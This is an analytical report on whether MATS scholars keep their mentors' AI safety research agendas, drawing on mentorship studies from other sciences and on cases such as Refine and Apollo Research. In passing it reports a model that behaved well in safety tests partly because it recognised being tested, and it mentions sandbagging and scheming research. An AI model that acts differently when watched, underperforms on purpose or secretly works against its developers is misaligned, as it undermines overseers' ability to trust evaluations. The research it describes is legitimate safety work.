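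Their main example comes from Anthropic. One of its models had stopped misbehaving in safety tests, partly because it could tell when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple technique. Turner's stream had helped pioneer steering vectors for language models, so a method from one stream became a leading example in another mentor's agenda without a student moving between them. A former scholar's methods may therefore come from widely read papers rather than from their mentor.

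Some of Nanda's former scholars changed direction with him. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) credits the post on the new approach to eight authors, including Engels, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai. Conmy now leads an applied interpretability team under Nanda. Chughtai had earlier written a paper with Nanda, which MATS lists as research from the program, on the general rules by which small networks learn a type of mathematical problem. Nanda now does less of this kind of basic science. These three have probably kept closer to his current agenda than most of his alumni, since they helped write the post that defines it and Conmy works for him.

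Joseph Bloom is a better test because he works elsewhere. He was a scholar under Nanda in winter 2023-24, wrote a widely used software package for sparse autoencoders, and supervised a paper about them at LASR, another mentorship program. He now heads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, which recently published a study of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. In the study, one group tried to detect what another had hidden in a model. Nanda's team recommends tasks of this kind in its new approach, so Bloom and his former mentor have moved in similar directions.

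Bloom was not necessarily following Nanda. The post attributes the team's change partly to the field's disappointing results and partly to new opportunities from rapid AI progress, both of which Bloom could see for himself. When a mentor and a former scholar react to the same events in the same way, their papers will look as if one had influenced the other.

Nanda's newer scholars joined a different agenda. In summer 2025, some of them studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing faulty code, starts behaving badly in general. Others looked for ways to interpret models that reason at length before answering. ML Anthology's list of Nanda's publications, *Nanda, Neel*, includes 2026 papers on both topics. A 2023 scholar who still tries to reverse-engineer small networks would be following what Nanda taught at the time, but would be further from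 his current work than a 2025 scholar. The result of any retention study therefore depends on whether it compares former scholars' work with their mentor's agenda during the program or with the mentor's current agenda.

In this case, we know when and why the mentor changed his mind because his team published its reasons. One commenter thanked him for publishing them, since "most people pivot quietly".

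### Did the mentor cause the continuity?

Even where former scholars share their mentor's interests, the mentor may not be the reason. Conmy and Engels are the clearest examples of continuity in Nanda's stream, but he writes that they already had several strong interpretability papers when they became his scholars. They would probably have stayed in interpretability without MATS. Nanda says they still felt he added a fair amount, which is plausible, but he may have helped them do better research without influencing which research they chose.

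Self-selection makes it hard to tell whether mentorship is the reason former scholars keep their mentor's agenda. Scholars apply to mentors whose work already interests them, and mentors prefer applicants who share that interest. Applicants to Nanda's stream spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem before he accepts anyone. He suggests problems and is more excited by applications that match his interests, although he is open to any that show strong research skill. By the time scholars meet him in person, they have passed several tests of their interest in his agenda.

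In summer 2025, five of Nanda's eight scholars had done almost no interpretability research before. If most of them are still in the field in 2028, that would be better evidence of his influence than Conmy's career is. But it could still reflect self-selection, because they chose Nanda over dozens of other mentors, and a beginner can be as committed to a topic as someone who has published on it.

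Selection continues during the program. A scholar who loses interest in the mentor's agenda is less likely to get the mentor's endorsement for the extension, which would give them more time to finish a paper. In the analysis of MATS's publication records, scholars who stayed for an extension were usually more likely to have published than those who did not. A study based on papers would therefore tend to include the scholars who got along best with their mentors.

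Popular topics can also make retention look high. In winter 2023-24, 52% of MATS scholars' presentations were about interpretability, so a randomly chosen scholar would match an interpretability mentor's topic about half the time even if mentors had no influence. Retention will almost always look high with a broad category like "interpretability", but with a narrow one like "sparse autoencoders", Nanda and nearly everyone in his stream would appear to have left.

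### A study that would settle it

A convincing study would start with the papers each alumnus publishes in the first, second and third years after the program. Two readers who don't know which stream each scholar was in would label each paper's topic and method separately, using narrow categories. They would do the same for the mentor's papers from the two years before the scholar arrived and for those the mentor publishes later. Comparing the alumni's papers with the mentor's earlier work would show whether scholars kept what the mentor taught them, and comparing them with the later work would show whether they moved with the mentor afterward. Measures of topic overlap already used to study other sciences could supplement the readers' labels.

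Papers that a former scholar writes with the mentor need to be counted separately. They would appear in both people's records and match perfectly, so the measure would mostly pick up continued collaboration. First-year papers are also weak evidence, because many of them report work begun during MATS. The unlearning paper from Team Shard, for example, began in the winter 2024-25 cohort and appeared at a conference at the end of 2025. After its summer 2023 program, MATS wrote that a scholar's career is hard to evaluate until 3 to 12 months later. Changing agendas probably takes longer than finding a job, so the third year is the most informative of the three.

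A test of whether mentors shape their scholars' research agendas depends most on its comparison group. MATS has a waitlist for applicants whom mentors ranked too low for an offer. Applicants just below the cutoff wanted to work with the same mentor as those just above it, and the mentor nearly accepted them, so the two groups should have similar interests. If the applicants below the cutoff later work on the mentor's agenda almost as often as those above it, the mentor had little effect on that choice.

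The calculation could be quite simple. Let A be the share of accepted scholars whose main topic matches the mentor's original agenda, and B the same share among those who narrowly missed out. The subscript 0 means before they applied, and k is the number of years after the program:

effect in year k = (A<sub>k</sub> − A<sub>0</sub>) − (B<sub>k</sub> − B<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of both the scholars and the comparison group match the mentor's agenda at the start, and that two years later 60% of the scholars match it but only 45% of the comparison group do. The naive retention rate would be 60%, but the effect of having the mentor would be (60 − 40) − (45 − 40), or 15 percentage points. The other 45 points would come from interests people already had and from changes that affected both groups, such as a topic becoming fashionable.

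MATS already has much of the data such a study would need. Applications record applicants' earlier work, and *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, another part of the selection analysis, shows that reviewers grade scholars' research plans in each cohort. The grades barely correlate with later publications, but the plans would still show what each scholar intended to work on halfway through the program. MATS also keeps a record of alumni publications, which *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses to count papers and citations. Someone would still have to label the topics.

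People who narrowly miss out often get some of the same mentoring, which makes them an imperfect comparison group. In summer 2025, Nanda helped eight to ten of the people he had turned down after his online training phase to write papers, and five found other mentors at MATS. If he kept eight of about 32 people, as he planned for the next cohort, at least a third of his rejected finalists still got his help. Others apply again later. According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. To avoid a biased comparison, the study should keep everyone in the group the mentor first assigned them to, though this would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

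A useful second comparison would be with applicants whom one mentor ranked highly but who went to another. They also had the stipend, the office and contact with other scholars, so any remaining difference between them and the first mentor's scholars would be more likely to come from the mentor. Combined streams such as the megastream would also help, since their scholars have less say in who supervises them.

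A single cohort would be too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 45% at the usual level of statistical significance, a study needs about 170 people in each group. All of them must have published something, and many alumni haven't. Of the 51 people whose last cohort was winter 2023-24 or its extension, 33 had at least one publication on record. At that rate, finding 170 people with papers would require about 260 scholars, or between two and three cohorts of about a hundred. The true number would be higher, because scholars who share a mentor are not independent of one another. The study should also report how many people in each group stopped publishing, because someone who leaves research has not kept the agenda either.

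Only the first four programs, with about 157 alumni, ended at least three years ago, so the first three-year results would have to come from these small cohorts. Their mentors' rankings of applicants may not have survived in a usable form. The summer 2025 cohort won't reach the three-year mark until 2028. An outside researcher could label alumni's papers today, but would need MATS to share the mentors' rankings to identify applicants who were nearly accepted.

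## Do students in other sciences do better by following or leaving their mentor's topics?

Students in the natural sciences seem to do best when they keep some of their mentor's topics and add new ones. Those who stay close to their mentor's work during training tend to win more grants in their first ten years as independent researchers. Those who move some distance from their mentor's topics more often win prizes and earn high citation counts over a whole career. Researchers can follow tens of thousands of these students for decades through publication records and academic family trees. But the students trained for years, mostly at universities, and almost none of the studies used random assignment to mentors.

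### Students of future prizewinners

The main evidence for leaving a mentor's topics is about prizewinners. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, linked 37,157 mentors and students to the 1,167,518 papers they published in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They identified who mentored whom from doctoral records and online academic family trees.

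Good mentors attract good students, so Ma and colleagues grouped mentors who looked alike on 11 measures, such as field, year of first paper, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Ma and colleagues assumed that this mentor already had a talent for prizewinning research that did not yet show in the record. Students had no visible reason to prefer the future winner, so all the mentors in a group should have attracted equally able students. The study included a future winner's students only if they graduated before the prize.

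The two sets of students looked alike at first. They got their first jobs at universities of similar rank, and their IQ scores, available for a sample, did not differ significantly. Their later careers differed greatly. The table shows how much more likely the future winners' students were to achieve three kinds of success. The last column gives odds ratios, adjusted for other differences between students and between mentors.

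| Outcome for the student | Ratio in the raw data | Ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Wins a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Joins the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Does both and is in the top 25% of the field by citations | 5.4 | 1.5 |

Ma and colleagues summarize the benefit as a twofold to fourfold rise, although their adjusted figures run only from 1.4 to 2.1. An article from Uzzi's business school, Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), gives only the raw figure for the last outcome, rounded up to "almost six times". However, the adjusted figures may be too low, because the regression holds the students' own citations constant. If good mentors help their students write papers that others cite, the adjustment removes part of the benefit.

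The advantage took about ten years to appear. Until then, the future winners' students averaged 28 citations a year, compared to 37 for the others. Uzzi attributes this to controversial work taking longer to gain recognition. The slow start is also a reason to doubt the matching, since mentors with identical citation counts can work on problems that differ in risk. Students who like risky problems may have chosen mentors who like them too, and such students would probably start slowly and win more prizes later, whoever taught them.

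In the same data, students were more likely to achieve each of the three outcomes if their topics differed more from their mentor's, and less likely if they wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor. Judging by the regression table, a share of joint papers ten percentage points higher is associated with about 24% lower odds of winning a prize, though the number given in the paper's text works out to only about 14%.

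Ma and colleagues conclude that mentors pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem or present a result, and that students gain most when they apply it to something new. They did not measure tacit knowledge directly. Roberta Sinatra of the IT University of Copenhagen was impressed by the study's controls and told Chemistry World that the results "make total sense".

The finding about topics is less secure than the finding about mentors, because success could cause students to move away from their mentor's topics. Scientists probably write most of their joint papers with a mentor early on, so anyone with a long and productive career will end up with a small share of joint papers and a wide range of topics. The regression does not adjust for the length of the students' careers or the number of papers they wrote.

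Mentors may have a different idea of success. Ma and colleagues cite an older study of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly named people with careers nearly identical to their own as their most successful protégés. If MATS mentors think the same way, they may be more willing to endorse extensions for scholars who follow their topics.

### How far do successful students move?

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, asked how far students move from their mentor's topics and which of those topics they keep. In biology, exaptation is when a feature that evolved for one function later serves another. They think students reuse their mentor's knowledge in a similar way. Their preprint draws on about half a million mentorship records in chemistry, neuroscience and physics from 1960 to 2021, covering some 80,000 scientists with at least 20 papers each.

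To identify topics, Xing and colleagues built a network of all the papers by each mentor and student. They linked two papers if at least one later paper cited both. An algorithm then found clusters of closely linked papers, and any cluster of ten or more counted as a topic. If the mentor had no papers in one of the student's topics, that topic was new. The measure of departure is

R = number of the student's new topics ÷ number of all the student's topics

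In the paper's example, a student shares three topics with the mentor and has one new one, so R = 1/(3 + 1) = 1/4. The paper calls it "pure follow" when a student works only on the mentor's topics (R = 0) and "pure innovate" when a student works on none of them (R = 1). Every student in between, including the one in the example, counts as "follow and innovate".

Xing and colleagues compared students in general with an elite, the top 20% by citations. To cover whole careers, they included only people who first published before 1990. In all three fields, most of the elite both followed their mentors' topics and innovated. Pure following was more common among students in general than among the elite. Pure innovation was the rarest strategy in both groups, and slightly rarer among the elite.

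Part of this pattern is probably arithmetic. A student with only one topic must have an R of 0 or 1, so a student needs at least two topics to both follow and innovate. Elite students worked on more topics of every kind, which makes a mixture more likely even if they had no strategy.

Xing and colleagues divided each mentor's topics into primary ones, which had an above-median share of the mentor's papers, and secondary ones. Students got the smallest share of their impact from the mentor's primary topics. About 37% of students had more impact than their mentor in the secondary topics but not in the primary ones. Only 2% in chemistry and neuroscience, and 5% in physics, had more impact than their mentor in both. The researchers suggest that a mentor's primary topics are so well established that students have little room to stand out.

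Xing and colleagues also found an inverted U, meaning that students' impact was highest at a moderate distance from the mentor. They did not use R for this, so the result doesn't point to an ideal share of new topics. They counted the links on the shortest path between each of the student's papers and each of the mentor's, and took the average:

L = sum of all the path lengths ÷ (student's papers × mentor's papers)

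Suppose a student and a mentor have two papers each, and the four path lengths are 1, 2, 2 and 3. Then L, the average path length, is 8/4 = 2. A larger L means their work is less alike.

In all three fields, students' total citations rose with L up to a point and then fell. Among people with careers of at least 30 years, the pattern remained after adjustment for career length, early output, the mentor's citations and joint papers. The full models explain only 16% to 20% of the variation in students' impact, so distance from the mentor can explain only a modest part of why some students do better than others.

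The inverted U qualifies the simpler reading of Ma and colleagues, that students should get as far from their mentor as they can. The regression in the earlier paper has one term for topic difference, so its estimate can only go steadily up or steadily down. Xing and colleagues added a squared term, which lets the curve bend:

impact = a + bL − cL²

When b and c are both positive, as they were here, impact rises until L = b/(2c) and then falls. A student who drops all of the mentor's topics may well be past the peak. One who takes over one of the mentor's side topics and adds a new one is probably closer to it. However, Xing and colleagues measured citations, and the curve for prizes could look different.

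The preprint and the earlier paper share an author, Yifang Ma, and use the same online family tree, so the preprint is not an independent check. Xing and colleagues admit they can't tell how many students tried to become independent and then left academia. If many did, leaving the mentor's topics is riskier than it looks from the careers of those who stayed in academia.

### The case for staying close

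By contrast, *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, a recent paper by Ding, Liu and colleagues in *Organization Science*, found that students whose research overlapped more with their adviser's did better at winning grants early in their careers. The study covered 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained in the labs of 5,632 US advisers between 1985 and 2009.

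According to HKU Business School's summary, which has the same title, the study covered these scientists' first ten years as independent faculty. Overlap was associated with a higher chance of winning an R01, the US National Institutes of Health's main grant for independent projects. It was also associated with more papers, citations and top-cited papers.

Ding and colleagues considered why working on an adviser's topics might help or hurt students. Students may pick up more tacit knowledge from an adviser who works on the same problems, or benefit from the adviser's reputation. Overlap could also make them look dependent or put them in competition with their adviser. The overall relationship was positive, so the benefits evidently outweighed the disadvantages. After comparing fields of different maturity and advisers of different status, Ding and colleagues concluded that tacit knowledge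 mattered more than reputation.

Ma and colleagues also credit tacit knowledge, but for the success of students who leave their mentor's topics. Because tacit knowledge could explain both results, it doesn't help much in choosing between them, at least until someone measures it directly.

Ding and colleagues found no relationship between how much students' work overlapped with their adviser's and how disruptive the students' early papers were, despite the common worry that students who follow their adviser will do unoriginal work. Researchers usually call a paper disruptive if later work cites it without also citing the papers it built on.

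Everyone in this sample had already become a faculty member, so the results can't show whether overlap helped or hurt people who wanted a faculty job and didn't get one.

### Students with two mentors

Students who leave one mentor's topics often take up another's. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who had one mentor for their doctorate and another for their postdoc. The data contain 18,856 combinations of a student and two mentors, with 12,853 different students.

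Liénard and colleagues counted students as successful if they later trained at least one graduate student or postdoc, and about 60% had trained nobody. This is the outcome in these studies closest to an intellectual lineage, which needs a third generation, but it doesn't show whether that generation worked on anything the first mentor cared about.

Liénard and colleagues turned the abstracts of each person's papers into a list of 400 numbers representing their content, then measured how similar the lists were. They left out papers that a student and mentor had written together, which would have made the two look more alike. Students were more likely to train someone themselves if their work resembled each mentor's, and also if their two mentors had less in common. The researchers conclude that successful students combine ideas from areas that had little contact before.

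Support for this conclusion is weaker in the final statistical model, which covers 2,109 of the combinations. In that model, students still did better if they were similar to their postdoctoral mentor and if their two mentors were unlike each other. But the model leaves out similarity to the doctoral mentor because including it did not improve the predictions. The remaining results would also fit students who simply left their first mentor's field for their second mentor's.

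*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied more than 95,000 mathematicians and researchers in related parts of physics and chemistry. Students generally benefited from having several supervisors. Those whose supervisors had diverse expertise were more likely to train many people later, but also more likely to train no one.

### Early overlap and later distance

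These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured students' topics at different points in their careers.

| Study | When it measured topics | Measure of success | What went with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Whole career | Prizes and Academy membership | More distance |
| Xing and colleagues | Whole career | Citations over a career | Moderate distance |
| Ding and colleagues | During training | Grants and papers in the first ten years | More overlap |
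| Liénard and colleagues | Up to the end of the postdoc | Training others | Closeness to the postdoctoral mentor, and two dissimilar mentors |

All four results could be true of the same person. A student might stay close to the adviser's topics during training, win grants for that work, and be working on very different topics thirty years later.

Xing and colleagues found some evidence for this sequence. In chemistry and neuroscience, students who wrote more papers with their mentor in their first five years had more impact over their careers, while those who wrote more joint papers after that had less. In physics, even early joint papers were associated with lower impact. Students' new topics gained impact slowly, typically overtaking the mentor's primary topics only after about twenty years. Students who surpassed their mentor reached that point sooner, and they had concentrated on the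 mentor's secondary topics from the beginning.

A mentor's connections seem to stay useful for longer than joint work with the mentor does. In all three fields, students who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more impact. A student can therefore leave the mentor's agenda and still benefit from the mentor's network.

None of these studies directly tested whether students who follow their mentor's topics first and leave them later do better than similar students who leave at once. Students who are free to leave gradually may also have more secure jobs or more generous mentors, and either could explain their success.

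### Separating influence from choice

Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, found that young biomedical scientists took up patenting from their advisers. They studied patenting because students choose mentors largely for their topics, and are less likely to choose them for whether they patent discoveries. They argue that people pair up on the few things that matter most to them, and are then influenced by each other's other attitudes and habits. A student might join a lab to study a particular protein, for example, and only later learn to think about patents.

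Some students may still have preferred an adviser who patented, so the researchers used two statistical methods to correct for this. One method gives more weight to students who ended up with the less likely kind of adviser for their background, because there are fewer of them. If students with a certain background have a probability p of getting a patenting adviser, those who got one receive a weight of 1/p, and those who didn't receive 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.8, the weights are 1.25 and 5. After weighting, the two groups should have similar backgrounds, so any remaining difference in patenting is more likely to come from the adviser. But the method can only correct for differences that the researchers recorded.

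Their other method, instrumental variables, can also account for unrecorded differences. It requires something that affects which adviser a student gets but has no other influence on whether the student later patents. At MATS, researchers might be able to use cases where a mentor withdrew after applications closed, because that mentor's applicants would have gone to other mentors for reasons unrelated to their own interests.

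Random assignment would be more convincing than either method. Ma and colleagues consider it impossible in real settings because it could harm students' careers. But in *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang randomly assigned each student in an entrepreneurship class a mentor who either was or wasn't an entrepreneur. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to pursue entrepreneurial careers, especially if their parents weren't entrepreneurs. So even a mentor in a class can affect what students do next, although joining a startup is a different decision from choosing a research topic.

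Azoulay and colleagues' approach could be adapted to look for mentors' influence at MATS. Scholars probably don't choose mentors for their willingness to publish failed experiments or their views on working at AI companies. If two mentors work on similar topics but differ in these respects, and their former scholars later differ in the same way, the mentors are a likely cause.

### How much of this applies to MATS?

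The students in these studies had far more time with their mentors than MATS scholars do. In Liénard and colleagues' data, the average postdoc alone lasted 4.1 years by 2015, and it came after a doctorate. Even scholars who extend leave MATS within about 15 months, so Ding and colleagues' advice to stay close during training may mean little for them. A scholar who goes on to a doctorate will also have at least one other mentor, who will probably have more time to shape their interests.

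The measures of success come from universities and don't fit AI safety very well. A former scholar who does excellent research at Anthropic but never trains a graduate student or postdoc would not count as a success for Liénard and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues would not have included that person in their study. Citations and prizes also don't measure whether someone's research made AI systems safer. An agenda may need several people to check and extend earlier results, even if each of them would become better known by starting something new.

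MATS is also too young for most of these comparisons. In Ma and colleagues' data, students whose mentors later won prizes were behind for about ten years, and the oldest MATS alumni finished less than five years ago. If the same pattern held at MATS, the mentors whose scholars have the best publication records today might not be the ones whose scholars do best in the long run. The delay could well be shorter in AI safety, where topics come and go within a few years, but nobody has measured it.

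Even R would be misleading for recent alumni, because most who had any topics at all would appear to be pure followers. A topic needs at least ten papers to count. In a topic the scholar shares with their mentor, the mentor's papers count toward the ten, so a single paper by the scholar could be enough. In a new topic, all ten have to be the scholar's own, so a former scholar with five papers on something their mentor never studied would get no credit for it.

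Ma and colleagues' matching would be just as hard to repeat with MATS mentors. They could look for similar mentors among thousands of scientists, but MATS has far fewer mentors, and few would have a close match on all 11 measures.

If the pattern from other sciences holds for AI safety, agendas will change as they pass from mentor to scholar. Suppose each generation has an R of 1/4 and passes on its topics at random. A scholar would then get three quarters of their topics from the mentor, but only 9/16 (56%) of the topics of that scholar's own students would come from the original mentor. In practice, the choice of topics would not be random. Successful students in Xing and colleagues' data did especially well in their mentor's secondary topics, so the main agenda could be the part of a mentor's work that the most successful scholars are least likely to continue.

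## Can these programs produce new agendas as well as followers?

MATS mostly trains people for existing agendas, but a few of its alumni have founded organizations to pursue different ones. The two best known are Apollo Research, which took up a variant of the agenda of its founder's mentor, and Timaeus, whose agenda came largely from a mathematician outside MATS. In 2022, a program called Refine tried to produce new agendas by doing without specialist mentors, but its organizer concluded that it had failed.

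### The worry about deference

In 2023, Ryan Kidd, now one of the two executive directors of MATS, answered critics who thought that programs like his were growing the field too fast. His post, *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, addressed several of their claims, including that scholars might defer to their mentors and adopt their conclusions without examining the assumptions behind them. Kidd called the concerns real and important. If a mentor is wrong about how AI systems are likely to fail, and ten scholars accept the mentor's view, eleven people will share the same mistaken view although only one of them has looked into the question.

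Kidd described several safeguards at MATS, including encouraging scholars to "own" their projects and not to defer unnecessarily to mentors or other experts. The MATS FAQ still describes each scholar's project as independent, with input from the mentor. But MATS told applicants in January 2026 that scholars typically work out the project's scope with their mentor in the early weeks. A scholar can take full responsibility for a project without questioning its premises.

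The most concrete safeguard was the research plan. About a month into the program, scholars had to describe a threat model (how AI could cause a catastrophe), a theory of change (how their project would make that less likely) and a schedule of work. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for summer 2024, asked for two to five pages and estimated that they would take five to eight hours. Graders could give up to 20 points for the threat model and up to 40 each for the theory of change and the planned activities and outputs. The theory of change score depended partly on whether scholars had identified their key assumptions.

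Writing down these assumptions could well help scholars notice which ones they had adopted from their mentor, but the rubric gave no points for saying where they disagreed with the mentor. MATS told scholars to expect their mentor to read the plan, and scholars needed the mentor's support to get an extension. A scholar who doubted the mentor's threat model therefore had little reason to say so in the plan. MATS also modeled the plan on an ideal grant application, which is meant to persuade a funder rather than to question the applicant's own premises.

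MATS appears to have kept the research plan, although its FAQ now says only that scholars "traditionally" submit one. MATS announced that extension decisions for summer 2026 would depend on both double-blind review of scholars' milestones and their mentor's endorsement. Because reviewers won't know whose work they are reading, the mentor's opinion should count for less.

The plan is the only safeguard that has produced data resembling a test. The MATS selection analysis measured the correlation between scholars' plan scores and their mentors' ratings, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. It was 0.23 in winter 2024-25, 0.11 in summer 2025 and 0.06 in winter 2026. The author suggests that the plans may measure something mentors don't value, or that the scores are mostly noise. Mentors might not reward the independent thinking that produces good plans,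 but random scoring would give an equally low correlation.

In a MATS survey in winter 2023-24, scholars estimated that their ability to construct a theory of change had improved by an average of 1.25 points out of ten. However, a scholar can also improve at this by learning to defend the mentor's agenda rather than developing a new one.

Kidd also argued that scholars have far more contact with peers than with mentors, so they hear views from other streams and examine each other's assumptions. Scholars in the same stream usually shared an office, but MATS tried to split them up in housing and discussion groups, and it invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another. Randall Collins's theory gives some reason to expect this to help, since he thinks new positions develop in opposition to rivals.

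Scholars still live, eat and work together, and MATS still runs seminars. In the comments on his late 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that MATS had also tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but that scholars generally engaged with them less than with the seminars. One commenter thought this was because scholars had to compete for extension funding. Kidd replied that most scholars now got an extension, so the pressure might not be that great.

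By 2023, several scholars had switched mentors during the program because their interests had diverged. The current FAQ doesn't mention this option. It is also unclear whether MATS still tells scholars to "download but don't defer", which means learning how the mentor thinks about the problem without treating that view as settled.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any of these safeguards reduces deference. A simple test would be to ask scholars, in the first and last weeks, which of their mentor's main assumptions they accept and why. Someone outside the stream could then judge their reasons. Agreement alone would not show deference, because the mentor may be right.

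### Too much deference or too little

The critics had also complained that programs like MATS diluted the field with naive views. A commenter on Kidd's 2023 post pointed out that dilution and excessive deference are nearly opposite failures. Dilution happens partly because newcomers learn research skills and taste from one another instead of from experienced people, so too little deference can cause it. The commenter thought that discouraging deference would do more harm than good, and that newcomers should at first expect to learn from those who know more.

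MATS replied that it selected scholars partly for their ability to absorb a mentor's thinking, because the field would fill up with overconfident newcomers repeating basic mistakes if nobody learned from experts. It said it also had scholars debate with their peers, to keep the field from getting stuck in its existing approaches, as it would if everyone simply accepted what experts told them.

Still, Kidd recommends time with peers as a remedy for deference, while the commenter says it causes dilution. It probably works best for scholars who already understand their mentor's position well enough to argue about it. In such a short program, scholars have to learn that position and question it at nearly the same time, mostly among peers who are also new to the field.

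### Refine, a program without specialist mentors

Refine is the closest thing to a comparison with MATS, because it lasted about as long but did not match newcomers with specialists. Adam Shimi ran it for Conjecture, an AI safety company, from August to October 2022. Refine was for conceptual research, which is research on what the alignment problem consists of and what could solve it, done mostly without experiments.

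Shimi gave his reasons in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought that no existing approach was likely to be a full solution and that difficult discoveries had often come from combining many partial views, so the field needed people working from very different angles. But newcomers mostly learned from the few established conceptual researchers and picked up their "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what kind of problem alignment is, which would make it hard for them to explore a very different approach. He described MATS as an "accelerated PhD model" that produced more researchers for established agendas.

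Shimi's argument is plausible, but he did not support it with data on what MATS scholars went on to do. Working without a specialist mentor also doesn't free anyone from inherited assumptions. Refine's reading list, which participants were to discuss before the program started, included essays by Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Nate Soares, all of whom have mentored at MATS.

The program began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to reason about alignment. In the remaining ten weeks, each of the five participants developed their own ideas and discussed the assumptions, interesting parts and limits of each one with Shimi. If this raised promising questions, the participant pursued them. Otherwise, they wrote the idea up and tried a new direction. Shimi gave everyone feedback as a generalist, which he hoped would pass on fewer commitments than a specialist's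 advice.

Refine was meant to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas". In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, written a few weeks after the program ended, Shimi judged that none of the five participants had met that goal. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (work that helps the field grow), and the fifth felt they needed more training first.

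By other measures, Refine went fairly well. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. All of them said they would highly recommend the program and that it was more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

Shimi blamed the failure partly on who applied. He had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, who already supplied much of the field, so he had no real chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes and cope with the difficulties of independent research. Each of the five was weak in at least one of these areas.

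Finally, Shimi faulted the program itself, in which he and the participants had mostly discussed two of his frameworks and the participants' own ideas. He now thought they should have started with a survey of the field, explicit exercises and a serious effort to find holes in existing models of alignment. If he is right, people who want to leave the established agendas need to know more about them. Generalist mentors also seem to have commitments to pass on, since two of Shimi's frameworks took up so much of the discussion.

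MATS recruited from much the same communities. In 2023, Kidd presented this as an advantage because it attracted people who wanted to reduce the risks of AI rather than make it more powerful. MATS also required scholars to know the material of an introductory AI safety course. It no longer requires prior AI safety experience, so its applicants may now be more varied than Refine's were.

Shimi came to doubt the goal as well, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this could make sense if there was plenty of time or if he had no ideas of his own, but he had a plan and preferred to work on it. Conjecture had no plans for a second cohort.

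A commenter in a later discussion thought Shimi had been too harsh, because even a very good program would rarely produce a new direction and most of its successes would be variations on existing approaches. The commenter also thought three months was clearly too short. Another commenter suggested judging whether participants were on their way to promising new directions, which established researchers could assess much earlier.

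Five participants are too few to establish much, whichever standard we use. If each had an independent chance p of producing a new agenda, the chance that none of them would is

(1 − p)<sup>5</sup>

If p were 20%, which would be an impressive rate, five failures would still happen about a third of the time. The chance of five failures falls below 5% only when p is above roughly 45%, so the result rules out an exceptionally successful program but is consistent with a good one.

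Refine also had no control group, so we don't know what the five would have done at MATS, or how many MATS scholars from the same year would have met Shimi's standard. When a commenter asked him about such figures for MATS, he didn't know of any. Refine's failure is therefore weak evidence against his claim that apprenticeship discourages new agendas, and no evidence that MATS does better.

Kidd's description of MATS suggests it wouldn't score highly either. In the 2025 discussion, he was confident that MATS was getting better at training researchers, "predominantly as 'Iterators'", who make steady experimental progress on existing agendas. He thought strong "Connectors", the more theoretical type, had become a smaller share of scholars, although their number had generally grown with the program.

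One MATS mentor in the same discussion found most of the projects at a recent poster session fairly shallow. He thought scholars' careers benefit most from work that other people can easily evaluate, even when mentors want them to think carefully. As an intern in 2017, he had spent three months mostly thinking and produced only some blog posts, but he believed the experience had nudged him toward deeper work. For his latest cohort, he chose scholars who seemed happy to do the same. Refine did not test this approach, which keeps the mentor but removes the pressure to produce.

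### Apollo Research and Timaeus

Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland were both scholars in Hubinger's Deceptive AI stream in winter 2022-23. Within a year, each had co-founded an organization, but only Hobbhahn's focused on deception.

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) introduced the new organization in May 2023. Its founders planned to detect AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them by pretending to share their developers' goals. At first, one group tested how models behave while the other developed interpretability methods, which the founders thought were not yet ready for the most advanced models. They hoped to eventually combine the two approaches and use the results to advise companies and governments.

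Apollo's agenda is best described as a variant of Hubinger's, since it took the problem his stream was named after and turned it into a set of measurements. In a job announcement later that year, Apollo Research (2023) described breaking "deceptive alignment" into the abilities it would require, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, and tracking how these grow in more capable models. Apollo's interpretability work had other sources, including Lee Sharkey, another founder. Hobbhahn's posts from his time at MATS were also about interpretability, so he may have become more interested in his mentor's central problem after the program than during it.

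Apollo's founders distinguished their "narrow and deep" approach from the broader one of ARC Evals, an existing team that tested models for dangerous capabilities, but they thought another team would be worth having even without such differences. Apollo's main subject has hardly changed since. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo evaluates models for OpenAI, Anthropic and others before release, and studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. It also sells software for monitoring AI coding agents, which is further from anything Hobbhahn could have taken from Hubinger's stream.

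This kind of variant is no worse an outcome than an entirely new agenda. Students in other sciences tended to do best when they kept some of their mentor's topics and added new ones, and Alex Cloud did something similar in Team Shard.

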